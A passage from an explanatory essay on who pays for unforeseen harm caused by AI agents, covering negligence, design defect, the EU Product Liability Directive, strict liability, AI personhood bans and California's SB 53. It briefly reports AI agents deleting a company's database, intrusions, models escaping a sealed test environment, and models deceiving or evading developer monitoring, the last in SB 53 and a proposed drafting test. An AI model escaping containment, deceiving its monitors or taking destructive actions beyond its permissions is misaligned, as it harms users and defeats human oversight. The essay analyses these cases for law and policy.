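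Lawmakers could do more damage because they can change who is liable in every case at once, for instance by making AI a legal person. In California, vivid language had no such effect. The privacy committee's staff retold the story of Amodei's circling boat and compared it to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it threatens to flood the workshop. They concluded that "humans are on the hook for harms they cause". Krell described AI as the one acting even when celebrating a law against blaming it, saying in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* that AI had "coaxed children into self-harm".

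Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, focuses instead on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. Under such a rule, a developer whose model does something nobody intended has a strong defense, and can make it without describing the model as a creature or even as autonomous.

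## Who pays for harm that nobody foresaw?

A driver who hits someone by accident can still have to pay, because most accident cases depend less on intention than on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected this kind of harm. California's AB 316 bars companies from using the defense that an AI acted by itself, but lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that victims need to show that the harm was foreseeable in negligence, product liability and strict liability alike, while AI companies often claim that they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision. If the companies are right, either the victim bears the loss or somebody pays for a harm they could not have expected.

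### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, the instructions help determine who is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Instructions can't divide responsibility this way for a learning machine, because no manual can list everything it will do.

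Matthias's best example is an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. Neither Sony nor the parents told it to gallop. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and that the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms". This is closer to what critics of creature images fear than anything in Clark's speech, because Matthias talks of organisms while arguing for excusing the maker. But his argument depends on the loss of control and would work without the comparison to organisms.

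Matthias weakens his argument in a footnote. He concedes that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly describing its dangers, even if there was no safer machine to sell. That covers much of the complaint the injured child's parents would make. Sony would have chosen to sell a robot that could change its gait around small children, even though the company didn't choose the gallop itself.

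Matthias also mostly does not separate moral responsibility from legal liability. It may be unfair to blame an engineer for the gallop, but a company can pay for an injury without anyone holding it morally at fault. He notes that society spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. A company can also spread it through its prices. His hardest cases are machines that keep learning after they are sold, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer changes them.

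There could be a real gap in liability if no company were left to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. It suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owners don't appear, without assuming that the ship is conscious.

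### The car in the garage

Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) raised the problem in American law. Calo prefers the word "emergence" to "autonomy" because he sees little gain in pretending that present robots have "anything like intent". Engineers want emergent behavior because it may produce solutions no human would have thought of. But it can also injure people in ways nobody could have foreseen. Calo thinks courts may eventually need a test other than foreseeability.

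A 2018 column in Communications of the ACM describes a hypothetical driverless hybrid car whose designers have programmed it to save fuel and allowed it to experiment. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its gasoline engine in the garage overnight, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks, but not the possibility that the car would run its engine in the garage.

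Calo doubts that even strict liability would help the victims' relatives, because it still requires that the defendant could have foreseen the category of harm. A demolition company has to pay if its explosions make a nearby parking garage collapse, even if it was careful. But in 1954 a court in Washington State ruled that a company did not have to pay when vibrations from its blasting led mink on a nearby farm to eat their young.

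The car seems an easier case than the mink. People have long known that an engine running in a closed garage can kill, so designers who let software decide when to start the engine have good reason to ask where the car will be parked. A demolition crew has little reason to ask whether its work will frighten mink. The recent AI incidents are more like the car case. Nobody predicted the specific command that deleted PocketOS's database, but data loss is a familiar kind of harm.

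### A cold night

Suppose a company trains a model and sells it as a home agent that controls the heating and appliances. In tests that simulated winters, power cuts and faulty sensors, the agent never turned off the heating in cold weather. Then, on a night of hard frost, it turns off the heating in a real house, for reasons no test had shown. The occupant, an 80-year-old woman, is asleep, and her injuries cost $100,000.

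In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that US courts may consider foreseeability at each stage of a negligence claim (duty of care, breach and causation). Abungu gives the example of an agent that turns on a stove while the resident sleeps, and expects the plaintiff and defendant to describe the risk differently.

The company will describe what happened in detail: an agent that had passed every test turned off a working boiler on a freezing night, and nobody can say why. No reasonable person would have predicted that. The occupant will say only that an agent in charge of the heating did something unexpected and left somebody in the cold, which was an obvious danger. She could get $100,000 from a judge who accepted her description and nothing from one who accepted the company's.

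The choice also affects whether the company counts as careless. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a backup thermostat that keeps the house above 12°C, whatever the agent does, costs $20 per home. The probability of this exact shutdown might have been one in ten million, which makes the expected loss one cent, far less than the thermostat costs. But if the probability that the agent does *anything* unexpected that leaves someone dangerously cold is one in 2,000, the expected loss is $50, and the company should have fitted the thermostat.

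The broader description is the right one here, because the thermostat would protect her whatever the reason for the shutdown. Its value therefore depends on the total chance of a shutdown from any cause. But the description can't be too broad, since "something might go wrong" is foreseeable for any product. A fair description, such as "the house gets too cold", is specific enough for the company to know what to guard against.

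Abungu wants the law to favour victims more, arguing that developers choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability and so shouldn't escape liability by citing the unpredictability they created. In Abungu's view, courts should accept from the start that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and focus on whether the company was careless and how directly its conduct caused the injury. This slightly overstates how far unpredictability is a choice. Abungu's own article describes how far researchers still are from understanding large networks, so a developer can't simply choose an equally capable model that behaves predictably, though it can decide not to put an unpredictable one in sole charge of a boiler.

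### What the developer said beforehand

If a court accepts the broad description, the occupant's lawyers will want to show what the company knew about its agents. Suppose one of its executives had publicly said before the sale what Clark said in 2025, that people were dealing with a "mysterious creature" and not a predictable machine. American courts generally allow a party to use its opponent's statements as evidence. The lawyers could read the statement to the jury and ask how the company can now call unexpected behavior unforeseeable.

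No court appears to have ruled on whether descriptions of AI as a creature can serve as evidence, and legal scholars don't seem to have written about it. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) comes closest. It predicts that the plaintiffs in the combined ChatGPT cases will ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and any record of known risks. It also says that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument, which is premature because the only reason it gives is what the plaintiffs will claim.

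In his magazine article *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Gabriel Weil cites the 2023 statement in which Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they believe that, he argues, they should accept liability for creating such risks.

A speech like Clark's would be useful evidence but not decisive. It would show that the company knew its models could surprise it, but not that it knew of any risk to heating. An earlier complaint that the agent had turned off somebody's freezer would be far more damaging. The company might even quote the speech in its defense, as a warning that the buyer ignored. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the standard answer that a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. Either way, a developer that calls its product an unpredictable creature takes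 a legal risk.

### A badly designed product

The occupant could also sue over the agent's design. She would first have to show that the agent is a product rather than a service, a distinction that Character Technologies and OpenAI have raised. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), thinks it unclear how US courts will apply that distinction to language models. Calo mentions an older case in which an encyclopedia of mushrooms was wrong about which ones were poisonous. The encyclopedia didn't count as a product for this purpose because the fault lay in the information. An agent that comes in a box with valves and sensors is more likely to count as a product than one used through a phone subscription.

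Many courts then apply a risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits and usually requires a feasible safer design. The $20 thermostat is a safer design. The occupant doesn't have to explain why the model turned off the heating or which of its billions of weights should have been different, so the difficulty of tracing an output to particular programming matters much less here than in the chatbot cases. But the risk must normally have been foreseeable, and the company can again describe it narrowly to argue that it wasn't.

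Some courts, including California's, also allow a consumer expectations test. The Raines rely on it when they allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test favors the occupant even more, because people expect the heating to stay on in a frost, regardless of what the company foresaw. The company will probably have to pay the $100,000 under either test if the court treats the agent as a product.

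If a deployer had built the agent on another company's model, both companies might be liable. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that US states divide this liability differently. If a jury puts 70% of the fault on the deployer and 30% on the developer, the occupant can in some states collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which then has to recover $70,000 from the deployer. In other states the developer owes her only $30,000, and if the deployer is bankrupt she loses the rest.

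### The new European rules

The occupant would find it easier to claim compensation in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive defines software as a product, which avoids a dispute over whether it is a service, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If the home agent's maker had bought the model from another company, the model's developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

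A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. So the company can't argue that the agent was safe when sold and learned harmful behavior later. Matthias's robot dog would also be covered, as long as Sony could still update it.

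The occupant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume some of this for her:

- It presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence such as the agent's logs.
- Once there is a defect, it presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect, as hypothermia is of a house without heating.
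- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid paying if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it sold the agent or while it kept control of it. Whether this European version of "nobody could have known" succeeds again depends on how the defect is described. The company might succeed if the defect is a hidden quirk in the weights, but it will fail if the defect is that nothing kept the house warm when the agent misbehaved, because an engineer could have discovered that from the plans. The test also covers knowledge outside the company, so other developers' warnings about unpredictable agents would count against it.

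EU countries whose law already denies this defense may keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Others may remove it for specific categories of products if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. The company could therefore be liable in one country but not in another for identical agents. In most versions of the cold-night example, though, it would pay the full €100,000.

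The European Union rules also limit how much blame leakage can hurt a victim. A company can't reduce what it owes her because a third party, such as the installer, was also at fault, but it can if she was at fault herself. PocketOS would get nothing under the Directive, however, because the Directive protects only natural persons and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.

### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

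Under the traditional rule for wild animals in countries such as the US and Britain, a tiger's keeper pays for the harm it causes even if nobody could have predicted what that particular tiger would do, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. The rule relies on this broad description of the risk, so comparing AI products to wild beasts is a poor way to defend AI companies against liability for unforeseen harm.

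Dog owners, by contrast, traditionally pay only if they had reason to know that the animal was dangerous, which often means after the first bite. Calo asks whether a robot's owner should likewise be liable the second time it hurts someone. Under that rule, the occupant would get no compensation if hers was the first house to go cold. But unlike a single dog, the same model may run in 100,000 homes. A shutdown in any one of them warns the developer about the rest, so the developer should be excused only for the first shutdown across all the homes, not the first in each.

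Animal law also makes the keeper pay, not the breeder, and the occupant herself is the closest to a keeper that the agent has. Applied literally, the analogy would make her pay. Keepers are liable because they can cage the animal or get rid of it, but much of that power over an AI system stays with the developer, which can retrain the model or withdraw it from every home at once.

Weil wants to extend strict liability, the rule for tigers and dynamite, to the most advanced AI. The law already imposes it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. He thinks negligence falls short because courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but never whether it was reasonable to drive such a big car. Similarly, they would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not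 whether it should have released a system it doesn't understand. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests treating the training and deployment of AI with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous, which would make unpredictability a reason for liability.

This would extend the law considerably, and Weil presents it as something that courts or legislatures could still do. Today the occupant would probably lose on this ground, because a heating controller seems much less dangerous than dynamite and home agents may soon be too common to count as abnormally dangerous. If a court accepted that training the underlying model was abnormally dangerous, the developer would have to pay the $100,000 without any proof of carelessness. The harm would still have to come from what makes the activity dangerous, so the developer would be liable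 on this ground for an unexplained shutdown but not for a fall over the box the agent came in.

| Rule | What decides the case | Who probably bears the 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | How broadly the court describes the harm, and whether a reasonable precaution was missing | The company on a broad description, the occupant on a narrow one |
| US design-defect law | Whether the agent is a product, and whether a safer design was feasible or buyers could expect better | The company, if the agent is a product |
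| EU Directive | Whether the company can rebut the presumptions or prove that nobody could have discovered the defect | The company, in most versions of the facts |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whether courts extend the rule to advanced AI | The occupant today, the developer under Weil's proposal |

### Objections to strict liability

One objection to strict liability is that it would slow useful work. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written in fear of a new technology suppress experiments and protect established companies. This argument applies mainly to special new rules, and strict liability for dangerous activities is an old rule. Even so, it could favor established companies, because the largest developers could afford the insurance more easily than a start-up.

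Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and continue. That holds only if developers can charge for the benefits. A model that helps find a new drug also benefits patients who never pay the developer. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may be too cautious. For foundation models, the large models on which other companies build, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, with qualifications, because it is general and flexible.

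Another difficulty is that liability policies, as Weil understands it, tend to max out at around $10 billion. That would easily cover the harm in one cold house, but copies of a model can fail at the same time. If a faulty update turned off the heating in 100,000 homes and injured one person in each as badly as the occupant of the cold house, the damages would total $10 billion. Once damages exceed what a company and its insurers can pay, the threat of even greater damages gives the company no further reason to be careful.

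For such cases Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. When an AI causes a small harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse, the developer would also pay for the disaster it risked. In the interview he imagines a system that had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths, and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use, the total is $81 billion. Spread over 1,000 smaller accidents, that adds $81 million to each.

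For an injury like the occupant's, this would be 810 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that the US Constitution limits that ratio, and that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. His scheme also depends on there being enough near misses. He calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times the maximum if there were ten. Nobody knows the true ratio of near misses to catastrophes. The cold night probably wouldn't qualify as a near miss anyway, unless the logs showed something more sinister.

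Liability also works badly, Weil admits, when the causal chain from act to harm is long. If one company publishes a powerful model and its rivals respond by carelessly rushing out their own products, people harmed by those products can't realistically sue the first company. Even a short chain can be hard to prove when several systems are involved. Calo discusses the rule that lets a court infer carelessness when, for instance, a barrel falls out of a warehouse onto a passerby. The victim must show that the defendant had exclusive control of the barrel. In a house where the boiler, the sensors and the agent come from different companies, perhaps nobody has exclusive control. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the occupant must still show whose system caused the heating to fail.

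### A caretaker without intentions

Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as agents in the legal sense, meaning that they act on someone else's behalf. These agents lack intentions but create risks for other people. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should judge a program's behavior by an objective standard and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. They think a company that uses an AI agent should owe others at least as much care as if it had used a human one.

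Suppose the occupant rents her home and the landlord used to employ a caretaker. If the caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating in a frost, the landlord would normally have had to pay for the damage, even if the landlord couldn't have foreseen it. On Ayres and Balkin's principle, the landlord can't escape that duty by replacing the caretaker with an AI. A reasonable caretaker would have left the heating on, so the landlord must pay if the AI turns it off, even if its reasons are never explained.

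The principle helps her less if she bought the agent herself, because then it was acting for her. She would have to sue its maker over the design, and it would matter again whether the harm was foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin don't apply the human standard everywhere. They compare a language model that produces false claims about someone's crimes to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and they leave open how far the human standard would apply to the maker of a home agent.

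In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would go further and treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. They rely on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies of their own. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to a program where a rule requires them, but their reason is that programs have no intentions. Neither proposal would change the result for the occupant, since she doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to freeze her. Ascribing intentions matters more in defamation, where American public figures must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts require this so that people won't be afraid to speak, and Ayres and Balkin point out that an AI program can't feel that fear.

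## How the dispute shapes rules for AI developers

The first recital of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution from February 2017, traces the dream of building intelligent machines from Frankenstein's monster through "the story of Prague's Golem" to the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Later in the resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to study several ways of paying for damage that robots cause. One was to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

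The argument for the electronic person is about foreseeability, and it would be just as strong or weak without the monster or the golem. The members wrote that existing rules work when a human could have foreseen and avoided the harm. They argued that robots that learn from experience would behave in "a unique and unforeseeable manner", so those rules would no longer identify anyone who had to pay. This is close to Matthias's responsibility gap. The members also wrote that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility. Mady Delvaux, who led the work, said the aim was to start a discussion about liability, not to recommend personhood as the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019).

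Electronic personhood could have cost victims money. Another option on the list would have limited the liability of manufacturers who paid into a compensation fund. A warehouse robot backed by a €50,000 fund might, for example, start a fire that destroys €200,000 of a neighbor's goods. If only the robot is liable and its maker owes nothing beyond the fund, the neighbor loses €150,000. The Parliament asked that victims not receive less merely because a machine had caused the harm, but this protection did not cover property damage.

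In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it, and quoted them as calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories thought that the Parliament overrated robots, understood little about unpredictability and had a picture of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". They also argued, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a robot can't be a legal person in the way a human is, because it would then have human rights, or in the way a company is, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

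The letter's best point is the one about companies. Fining a company works because people control its money and don't want to lose it. The argument about human rights is weaker, and James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies called it circular. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She used a creature image to argue that people should stay responsible. "Your cat makes autonomous decisions, too", she said, but nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

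The European Parliament dropped the idea of legal personality for AI in October 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25, states that AI doesn't need it because the harm AI causes is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". An amendment in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* has "always" instead of "nearly always", so the final text is slightly more compatible with Matthias's view.

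In 2017 the members had seen unpredictable behavior as a reason to consider making the robot pay for harm. By 2020 they saw it as a reason to hold operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, and they proposed a regime to do so. A system would count as high-risk if it could do significant harm in a way that was "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Operators included companies that continuously define a system's features and supply its data, which could include a developer that keeps updating its model. The EU never adopted this regime, though its new Product Liability Directive covers software.

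### Laws against AI persons

Some American states have pre-emptively banned AI personhood. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law came first, in 2022, and AI was only one of several things it covered. It denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (*Idaho Legislation*). *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood to nature, animals and sentient machines.

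Tennessee's law of April 2026 is only about machines. According to FastDemocracy, it excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The sponsors' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026), mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and people who had tried to run chatbots as candidates for office.

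Other sponsors worry that companies will shift responsibility onto AI. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The ban's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He also said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Clark, by contrast, had said that AI is no longer like a hammer, but the two don't obviously disagree about who should answer for accidents.

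Bans on AI personhood change little for now, because no American court treats an AI system as a person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that a ban "does not sharpen corporate accountability", since the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. California's AB 316 is better targeted, because it stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, without deciding whether AI is conscious or a person.

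AI Frontiers adds that a ban could prevent courts from seizing an advanced agent's assets or cutting off its computing power. A court might want to do so if an agent with its own goals caused harm and no human or company was clearly at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* similarly proposes "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an AI could face penalties without gaining a vote. This may matter one day for agents without owners, but in every recent incident described here, there was a company to sue. The Regulatory Review suggests a sensible compromise, a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it.

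### Verbs for machines, duties for companies

Most rules for AI don't mention personhood, but their drafters have to describe what the systems do. In May 2026, Brookings recommended that laws use operational verbs for AI systems, such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. It also recommended that laws specify which developer, deployer or operator has each duty. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule could state that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, which a named developer trained on specified data, with defined thresholds. An official could then check whether the contractor had kept to the thresholds.

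A harder phrase to rewrite comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually known as SB 53. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Among the incidents that a developer must report is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. Following Brookings, one might write:

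*The developer finds that its model has generated outputs that cause the developer's monitoring to record the model's actions incorrectly.*

This version puts the developer first and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model can deceive. An inspector could test it by comparing the monitoring records with the logs. But it is too broad, because it would cover a model that garbled its own activity report through a formatting error. The drafter could narrow it by adding that the model misreports its activity more often when its input suggests that somebody is watching. Engineers could test that by running the model with and without such signs. But the longer rule would miss a model that misled its monitors at every opportunity, which the word "deceptive" would cover.

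Brookings's advice is less helpful for behavior that no operator chose. It correctly stresses that people select the data, the objectives and the thresholds, but nobody at Cursor or PocketOS set a threshold for deleting the database. A law that regulated only what companies choose would barely cover the deletion itself. Drafters can solve this by writing the unwanted result into the duty, for example: "A deployer shall ensure that an agent cannot erase a customer's data without the customer's confirmation." Such a sentence is compatible with Brookings's advice, but a drafter who thought only about human choices might not see the need for it.

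Brookings claims only that better wording can improve results "at the margin", and notes that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor. In 2026, California's legislature wrote one such bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Although its name refers to robot bosses, the bill would place the duty on employers, forbidding them to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

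### Loss of control in California

SB 53 covers unintended model behavior and still makes clear who has to act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of model behavior, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" or engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording lets officials ask whether an act amounts to theft without first settling whether a language model can intend to steal.

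The law places all its duties on the developer. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. Any developer of a model above the law's computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A loss of control that causes death or injury counts as an incident even if nobody could have foreseen it.

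The definition also makes harm from a catastrophic risk reportable, but only if the risk is foreseeable. If a model unexpectedly destroyed $2 billion worth of data and hurt nobody, its developer could therefore argue that the law didn't require a report.

The thresholds are also high. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The same appears to be true of Claude's intrusions, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them. Even the OpenAI models that broke out of a sealed test environment in July 2026 probably caused nothing reportable, unless they had deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Investigators could learn a lot from such cases because the damage was small. The public will learn little from the reports that developers do file, because SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the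 Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary.

California's SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation. A State Senate press release states that it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", although the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law and that liability provisions were traded away. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It therefore uses AI's unpredictability to justify a duty on developers rather than to excuse them.

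### Auditors and human control

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

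Brookings would presumably dislike the name because it makes even ordinary software, such as a spam filter, sound like a superior being. But the accord assigns duties to six named companies, as Brookings advises. The accord's weaknesses are unrelated to its vocabulary. It is voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them.

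Outside auditors could still help with behavior that nobody intended. An auditor with access to the model and the logs could rerun tests like those that led to Claude's intrusions and ask why Anthropic chose one version of the model over another. How much access auditors get will therefore matter more than what people call the technology.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, bases his case for an international agreement on AI on the fear of losing control. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his call on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial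 use.

"Humans must remain in control" leaves out the company as thoroughly as "the AI went rogue" because it doesn't specify which humans. Staff at xAI controlled Grok's instructions in July 2025, and the change they made led to praise for Hitler. Disclosure and independent checks are more useful goals, since developers are the obvious people to disclose and to submit to checks. These goals do not yet bind companies. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. The American accord does have deadlines, and California's law has penalties despite its gaps.

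### The charge of regulatory capture

The Stack dates the published version of Clark's "creature" speech to October 13, 2025. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets the rules it wants, often rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also said that Anthropic was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

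Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard but, without one, had supported SB 53, including its exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, though the exemption isn't complete. A smaller company must still report incidents if it trains a model above the computing threshold, but few start-ups train on that scale. Sacks has a better case about how little the law demands of Anthropic. The legislators say in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly requires Anthropic to do what it was already doing, which makes it easy to support. That doesn't show that Anthropic's fear is insincere, and if the fear is real,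 Clark's call for compulsory disclosure would follow from it.

Sacks and the critics who worry about displacement of responsibility both think frightening talk about AI serves the companies that engage in it, but they disagree about how. Sacks thinks the fear leads to regulation, and he wants the states to regulate less. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors think fear of imagined digital minds distracts people from what companies are doing now, and they want those companies to answer for it. A legislator persuaded by Sacks might vote to repeal SB 53, while one persuaded by Gebru and Bender might vote to add the liability it lacks.

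SB 53 gives the displacement critics some support, since it concentrates on catastrophes and offers nothing to victims of smaller harms. But the same legislature passed AB 316 that year, so worry about catastrophes didn't stop legislators from dealing with ordinary lawsuits.

### Who pays under the new bills

A legislator could also use unpredictability as a reason to limit what developers owe, as the European Parliament did in 2017 when it listed limited liability among its options. Two state bills, presented as bans on AI personhood, would move liability away from developers in a different way.

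The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would prevent AI systems from being held liable. It would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from the system's operation. The developer could be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* takes the same approach and would void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI.

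These rules would work badly for the woman whose home agent turned off her heating on a freezing night. Because she bought and employed the agent, she would be responsible for the harm unless she could prove a defect, so the law itself would cause blame leakage. Ohio's bill defines "owner" to include a company that creates an AI system, so a court might also hold the developer responsible, but the bill doesn't make this clear.

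The Ohio bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that an AI's human creators did not specifically program. It never uses the term again and has no rule for such behaviors. According to AI Frontiers, the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, invokes the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. He does not defend the bill by appealing to the unpredictability of AI.

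New Jersey's Assembly is considering the opposite approach. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that Bill A5607 would class chatbots as consumer products and require providers to make sure their chatbots don't injure users. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, so it would gain little by showing that nobody had designed or expected a harmful answer. The duty is very broad, and legislators may want to narrow it for users who ignore a clear and correct warning. In mid-November 2026 the bill was still in committee.
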